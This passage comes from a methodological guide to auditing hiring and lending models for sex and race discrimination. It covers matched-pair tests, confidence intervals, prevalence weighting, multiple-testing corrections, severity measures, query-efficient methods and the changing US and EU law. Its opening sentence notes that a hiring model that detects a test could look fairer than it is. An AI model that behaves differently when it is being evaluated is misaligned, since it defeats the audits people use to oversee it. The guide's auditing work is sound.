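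A hiring model that detects a test could therefore look fairer than it is, but nobody has established how often this happens. This might be one reason Karvonen and Marks found so little bias with simple prompts. An auditor can reduce the risk by submitting one résumé at a time inside the employer's real prompt.

### A checklist for a credible text audit

1. Test the system as the employer uses it, with the same model version, instructions, company description, job advertisement, reasoning setting and cut-off. If a vendor serves many employers, test a sample of their prompts.
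2. Vary the prompt too. Include at least one lenient and one selective version, and report the results for each before averaging them.
3. Use dozens of names per group, and check in separate calls that the model associates them with the intended group. Repeat part of the test with another signal, such as pronouns or an affiliation.
4. List everything that differs within a pair. If the wording changes along with the name, test all combinations of the two.
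5. Put the names on unusual résumés as well as ordinary ones, for example with a long career break, a late change of occupation or a missing qualification. Include some résumés close to the cut-off.
6. Submit some identical résumés repeatedly, even at temperature 0, to measure how often decisions change by chance.
7. Confirm that the test can detect an effect. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) observes that studies rarely do this. Removing a required qualification should lower the result, and a test copy of the system with an instruction to favour one group should fail the audit.
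8. Show the model one candidate at a time, unless the real system compares candidates. In that case, test every pair in both orders. When Roy and colleagues put a stronger and a weaker résumé side by side, two of their four models usually chose the weaker one if it came second.
9. Test every output that influences a decision, including scores, summaries and suggested salaries.
10. Report the changes in each direction, the results for combinations such as Black women, and the number of combinations tested.
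11. Save the full prompts and answers with their dates, because a vendor may later change or withdraw the model.

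## Turning test results into an audit finding

Suppose an auditor has submitted 2,000 matched pairs to a lender's model, which always gives the same answer to the same input. The auditor drew profiles at random from a stated population and made each pair by switching sex and the features tied to it by definition. In 60 pairs, the man and the woman get different decisions. The model approves only the man in 48 and only the woman in 12.

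### The rate and its direction

The share of discriminatory pairs is 60/2,000, or 3 percent. Another random draw would have given a slightly different share. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/2,000), or 0.38 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 2.25 to 3.75 percent.

For the direction, the auditor can again use McNemar's test:

(48 − 12)²/60 = 21.6.

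This is far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, as Gao and colleagues did, gives a slightly more conservative value of 20.4. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 1 in 300,000 audits.

The approval rate is 1.8 points (36/2,000) higher for the men than for the matching women, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.6 points. The auditor should report both this figure and the 3 percent, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the 1.8 points.

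These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had made ten variations of each of 200 profiles, the 2,000 pairs would contain much less information, and the intervals should be based on the variation between the 200 profiles.

### Weighting by prevalence

The 3 percent figure comes from a set of test profiles in which a quarter are over 60, a share chosen to include enough older people. Only 5 percent of the lender's real applicants are over 60.

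| Age | Pairs tested | Only man approved | Only woman approved | Discriminatory pairs | Share of real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or under | 1,500 | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 95% |
| Over 60 | 500 | 36 | 6 | 8.4% | 5% |
| All | 2,000 | 48 | 12 | 3.0% | 100% |

Weighting by prevalence gives a rate of 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 8.4 = 1.56 percent, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.1 percent. The difference in approval rates shrinks from 1.8 to 0.7 points. If the auditor knows only that between 3 and 7 percent of applicants are over 60, the weighted rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.7 percent, before accounting for sampling error.

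In the table, the evidence that the model tends to disadvantage women comes mainly from the older profiles, which split 36 to 6. The younger profiles split 12 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance in about 24 percent of audits. The auditor can show that 12 particular younger women would fare better as men, but not that the model tends to disadvantage younger women.

The share of applicants harmed is smaller than the weighted rate, because when only the man in a pair gets the loan, only the women with that profile are harmed. Suppose 100,000 people apply, half of them women, with the same mix of profiles for both sexes. The model then refuses about 560 women it would have approved as men, and about 220 men it would have approved as women.

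### Pairs from a targeted search

Suppose the auditor also ran a search tool, which found 5,000 discriminatory pairs, all of which disadvantaged women. Adding them to the 2,000 random pairs would raise the share of discriminatory pairs from 3 to 72 percent and the McNemar statistic to about 5,000. Both numbers would be meaningless, because the tool kept only pairs whose decisions differed.

Unequal sampling can be corrected when each profile's chance of selection is known. The auditor tested older profiles five times as often as their prevalence warranted and could adjust the results for this. Results from a search tool can't be adjusted in the same way, because each profile's chance of selection is unknown and some profiles have no chance at all. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes auditing from red teaming, in which testers look for as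 many failures as possible without estimating how common they are.

A search can support a statistical claim if the calculation accounts for the search. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, start from a random sample of records with known outcomes and calculate how much the model's average error could rise if records were replaced with similar ones, subject to a limit on the total change. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of men and women, all of whom would repay a loan, and the model wrongly refuses 10 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Men and women with the same finances count as similar. If the limit allows a tenth of all the records to change from men to women, the average error rises from 20 to 22 percent. It would not rise if the two error rates were equal.

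The largest possible rise depends partly on which records happen to be in the sample. Xue and colleagues work out how much it varies between samples, which gives a confidence interval and a test with a known rate of false alarms. Such variation is usually estimated by resampling the data at full size, but that can fail because the maximum doesn't always change smoothly with the data, so they use other forms of resampling. They applied the method to COMPAS and found gender and racial bias. The method requires recorded outcomes, a manageable number of distinct profiles, and a defensible measure of who counts as similar.

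### Testing many combinations

If an auditor tests 200 feature combinations at the 5 percent level and the model favours neither sex in any of them, about ten will look significant by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the level by the number of tests, so a combination counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/200 = 0.00025.

The number of tests affects how many pairs the auditor has to build. If n pairs get different decisions and all of them disadvantage women, the probability of a result this one-sided arising by chance is 2 × 0.5ⁿ. Six such pairs are enough for a single test at the 5 percent level, but with 200 tests the auditor needs 13. If 5 percent of the pairs in a combination get different decisions, finding 13 takes about 260 pairs per combination.

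The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The auditor ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.00025. That combination and every combination with a smaller probability count as findings. If the four smallest probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.004, their limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001. This gives three findings, where Bonferroni would give one. On average, up to 5 percent of the findings may be false alarms. That is reasonable for a shortlist that the auditor will test again, but Bonferroni is safer for a final accusation about one combination.

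The number of tests includes every combination the auditor looked at, even those left out of the report. Some scans, such as the one by Boxer and colleagues, already allow for this.

If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a finding about one particular pair needs no statistical correction, because only claims about rates and tendencies depend on chance.

### Separating bias from noise

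If the model's answers vary between runs, some matched pairs will differ for reasons unrelated to sex. The auditor can estimate how many by submitting each man's profile twice, unchanged. If the two decisions differ in 20 of 2,000 cases, about 20 of the 60 differing pairs could be noise. Random changes should go each way equally often, so they would account for about 10 of the 48 pairs that disadvantage women and 10 of the 12 that disadvantage men. The difference of 36 stays the same on average, so the gap in approval rates is a better measure than the share of differing pairs.

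For borderline profiles, the share of pairs that get different decisions can be almost useless, as it was for the résumés in the previous section. If a model approves the man's version of a profile in 60 percent of runs and the woman's in 50 percent, the two versions get different decisions half the time, which is hardly more often than two identical copies would.

In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) tested a repaired model whose decisions were partly random, so they ran every query 100 times and used the average. For the borderline profile above, 100 runs of each version would still leave an error of about 14 points either way in the estimated gap. Reliably detecting the 10-point gap takes nearly 400 runs of each.

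An auditor with a limited budget may rerun only the pairs that differed the first time. The auditor then has to leave the first results out of the calculation, because they were used to select the pairs and some pairs differed only by chance.

### How severe the worst cases are

Besides prevalence, the auditor should report severity, which is how much the sensitive attribute changes the outcome for one person. One woman's score might rise from 0.49 to 0.51 if she were a man, and another's from 0.10 to 0.90. Each counts as one discriminatory pair, although the second case is far more serious.

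*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* proposes a way to measure the severity of discrimination in models that use several sensitive attributes. Its tool, HyFair, keeps a person's other features fixed and runs the model on every combination of the sensitive ones, such as sex, race and age. It sorts the scores into bins 0.05 wide, and the severity, k, is the number of bins that contain at least one score. If four versions of a person score 0.12, 0.14, 0.31 and 0.58, the first two share a bin, so k is 3. For one network trained on census data, HyFair found 2,245 discriminatory profiles, but on average only about four of them had the highest k found, 19 out of a possible 20. An auditor can start with those few.

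The count, k, has weaknesses as a measure of harm. Scores of 0.049 and 0.051 give k = 2, and so do scores of 0.01 and 0.99. If only sex varies and the form lists two sexes, k can't exceed 2. Because k measures how arbitrary the scores are, the auditor should also report the distance between the highest and lowest score. Testing many combinations of sensitive attributes also raises the chance that one is unrealistic.

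Monjezi and colleagues estimate the size of the worst cases directly. For each person they subtract the model's score from the score the same person would get with the sensitive attribute switched, so a positive difference means a disadvantage. For a network trained on census data, the average difference was −0.04 for white people and 0.03 for Black people. To describe the extremes, they use a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century:

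1. Calculate the difference for every recorded person in a group.
2. Check whether the largest differences, from the top 10 to the top 50, tail off quickly enough for a reliable estimate. If not, generate more artificial people who resemble the group and repeat the check.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the top 50 differences.
4. Use it to calculate the return level, which is the largest difference to expect in a given number of decisions.

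They then repaired the network with a standard method that aims at average fairness and calculated the return levels again.

| Decisions | White, original model | Black, original model | White, repaired model | Black, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

In 1,000 decisions about Black people, the auditor should expect one person whose score would be about 0.42 higher if the record said "white". The repair reduced an average gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.02 but made the worst cases much worse for both groups. Across the models and datasets in the study, repairs aimed at average fairness significantly worsened the extremes in 35 percent of cases. An auditor who checks a repair only by the average gap would miss this harm.

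The distribution fitted well enough to support estimates in 95 percent of the cases. However, the method changes only the sensitive attribute, so switching sex can turn a husband's record into one for a female husband, and some of the largest differences could come from such records. The auditor should check the top 50 pairs against the written matching rule before quoting a return level.

### Finding a region and confirming it

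Concentration is how much the discriminatory pairs cluster in a small region described by a few features. Suppose that, of the 42 discriminatory pairs among older profiles in the loan audit, 30 involve self-employed people, who make up 60 of the 500 older profiles. Those 30 pairs are half of all the discriminatory pairs but come from 3 percent of the pairs tested, which suggests a specific fault that the lender could repair.

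HyFair looks for such regions with a decision tree. It creates 5,000 variations of the worst cases, labels the 5 percent with the highest k, and trains the tree to separate them from the rest. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions. The tool tests a path by sampling new inputs that break its conditions, and keeps the path only if k is clearly lower for those inputs. For the census network, one path described people who weren't married, worked between 40 and 64 hours a week and had capital gains of at most $11,000, along with certain types of employer and countries of origin. The countries included the United States, Cambodia and England, which have no obvious connection, so part of the rule may reflect chance in the sample. Such rules and test cases still helped to repair the network, which reduced the number of discriminatory profiles the tool could find from 2,245 to about 770.

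An auditor should treat a region they have found as a hypothesis, because they chose it for its high rate. To test it, the auditor writes down the region's exact boundaries, draws new profiles at random from inside and just outside it, and applies the same matching rule.

| Over 60 | Original pairs | Discriminatory | Fresh pairs | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 60 | 30 (50%) | 200 | 76 (38%) |
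| Not self-employed | 440 | 12 (2.7%) | 200 | 6 (3%) |

The rate in the region falls from 50 percent in the earlier search to 38 percent on the fresh data. The auditor should report the fresh result, with its interval of 31 to 45 percent. Of the 76 pairs, 70 disadvantage the woman. The auditor made only one comparison on the fresh data, so the result needs no correction for the earlier search.

Self-employed people over 60 make up 12 percent of the older profiles, so if those profiles are representative, they make up about 0.6 percent of the lender's applicants. Among 100,000 applicants, half of them women, that is 300 women. The model would refuse 105 of these women (35 percent) but approve them if they were men.

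### Measuring a gap with fewer queries

An audit also needs to measure the gap between groups on ordinary cases. Two recent methods aim to do this with fewer queries, which would leave more of the budget for probes.

BAFA, the method of Hartmann and colleagues, works with language models that score texts. It measures how well a model ranks texts within each group, by the chance that a text with the relevant property scores above one without it, and reports the difference between two groups. The auditor needs a pool of texts for which the right answer and the group are known. After a first batch of queries, BAFA repeats three steps:

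1. Train two small language models that reproduce all the scores received so far within a set tolerance. Push one towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest.
2. Take the midpoint of the two gaps as the estimate. If they are 0.20 and 0.04, the estimate is 0.12, give or take 0.08. Stop if that margin is small enough.
3. Otherwise, query the texts on which the two small models disagree most.

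Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1 mini predicting people's occupations from short biographies. The table compares BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group.

| Task | Average error allowed | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
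| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving is a factor of 41, but this is uncertain because the figure for stratified sampling could plausibly be anywhere from 1,268 to 7,652. The last row means little because the true gaps in the biographies were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who always answered "zero" without querying the model would have met the 0.05 limit. The researchers knew the true gap and could see when the error fell below the limit, but a real auditor has to rely on BAFA's own margin. That margin is less dependable when the tested model differs greatly from the small ones, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee in that case. Training the small models repeatedly also takes a lot of computing time.

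Ajarra and Basu's method, ALeBi, is for owners who don't want an auditor to be able to copy their model. The auditor submits one person from each group, such as a man and a woman, and learns only the difference between the two decisions, which is 1 if the model approves the man but not the woman, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if the decisions agree. The average of these differences equals the gap in approval rates, however the auditor pairs the people. For example, if the model approves one of two men and neither of two women, either pairing gives differences of 1 and 0, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

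ALeBi starts with a set of candidate rules for how the groups compare. It draws random combinations of people, but queries one only if the remaining rules predict different answers, and then discards the rules that were wrong. It can take its estimate from any rule that remains at the end. Ajarra and Basu prove limits on the number of queries but don't give a single factor by which ALeBi reduces it. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's error was generally much smaller than that of two simpler methods, one that samples each group directly and one that first reconstructs the model. On the COMPAS data, its error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier active method, but this difference is too small to matter in practice.

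The guarantees assume that the true rule is among the candidates, which an outside auditor can't normally know. The basic method also assumes honest answers. In a sturdier version, the auditor asks about several similar combinations and takes the most common answer. When the model's owner tried to falsify 40 percent of the answers in one test, this version's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

Neither method replaces matched pairs. BAFA chooses from existing texts, and ALeBi compares people who may differ in every feature. ALeBi's results also don't show whether the model approved both people or refused both. An auditor using matched pairs should record which of these happened.

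### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

Anti-discrimination law in many countries distinguishes between treating people differently because of a characteristic (which American lawyers call disparate treatment) and applying a neutral rule that harms one group more (disparate impact). A matched pair is relevant to disparate treatment because it shows that the decision changed with sex or something tied to it, while a gap between groups in a real population is relevant to disparate impact.

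Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Disparate treatment usually requires intent, and a court would look for that intent in the people who built or used the model. A rule that explicitly takes sex into account is strong evidence, while a pair that differs only in proxies is easier to dispute. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), plaintiffs alleging disparate impact in employment have traditionally had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. If the employer answered that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, the plaintiff then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

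US federal agencies have largely turned away from disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would also let employers defend any practice rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the disparity. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

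Other agencies have moved the same way. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026. It now treats a school policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also cut back on disparate impact in August, but more narrowly (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The EEOC is also bringing fewer cases of all kinds. The law firm Littler (2026) counts about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, similar to the year before and part of a longer decline.

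Workers can still sue over disparate impact despite the agencies' retreat, because Congress wrote it into federal employment law in 1991 and a Justice Department opinion doesn't bind the courts. But if courts adopt the narrower reading, matched pairs will matter more, because they can help show that the model itself caused a disparity and that sex played a part.

State law can also be stricter. California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025 and cover both unequal treatment and unequal impact. Employers have to keep the relevant data for four years. In a dispute, it can matter whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. A careful audit can therefore help an employer, but may hurt one that ignores the results. New York City's Local Law 144 requires only rates and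 ratios for groups.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most software for recruitment and credit scoring, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. A feature combination missing from the training data could be such a gap, and probes can show whether the gap affects decisions. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

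A repair that reduces one kind of evidence of bias can increase the other. A lender could close a gap in approval rates by setting a lower approval threshold for women, but every woman who scored between the two thresholds would then form a discriminatory pair with a matching man, who would be rejected. After any repair, the auditor should measure both the gap in approval rates and the number of discriminatory pairs.

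### What the report must disclose

For the loan audit, the main finding could read: "The model treats self-employed applicants over 60 differently depending on their sex. In 200 fresh matched pairs drawn at random from this group, the model gave the man and the woman different decisions in 76 (38 percent, interval 31 to 45), and in 70 of these it approved only the man. The group makes up about 0.6 percent of applicants."

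To let others check such a finding, the report should disclose:

1. The exact system tested, with its version, settings, cut-off and the dates of the queries, and the access the auditor had.
2. The population that each rate describes, and the source and uncertainty of the prevalence figures.
3. The matching rule, when the auditor wrote it, and everything that changed within the pairs.
4. How the auditor chose the pairs, with random draws, hand-picked profiles and search results in separate tables. For a search, this includes the tool, its settings and the number of queries.
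5. All four outcomes for each combination, including the pairs in which both people got the same decision.
6. Rates with confidence intervals, before and after weighting.
7. Every combination tested, including those without a finding, and the correction for multiple tests.
8. How often identical inputs got different answers.
9. Results by realism band, and the rules that excluded any profiles.
10. The size of the score differences, if the system returns scores, and the most extreme pairs.
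11. The boundaries of any region the auditor found, and the results of the fresh probes inside and outside it.
12. The group gap among real cases, or a statement that nobody measured it.
13. Who paid for the audit, and what the model's owner could withhold, change or veto.
14. The pairs themselves, in a form that the owner can resubmit, unless they would reveal personal data.
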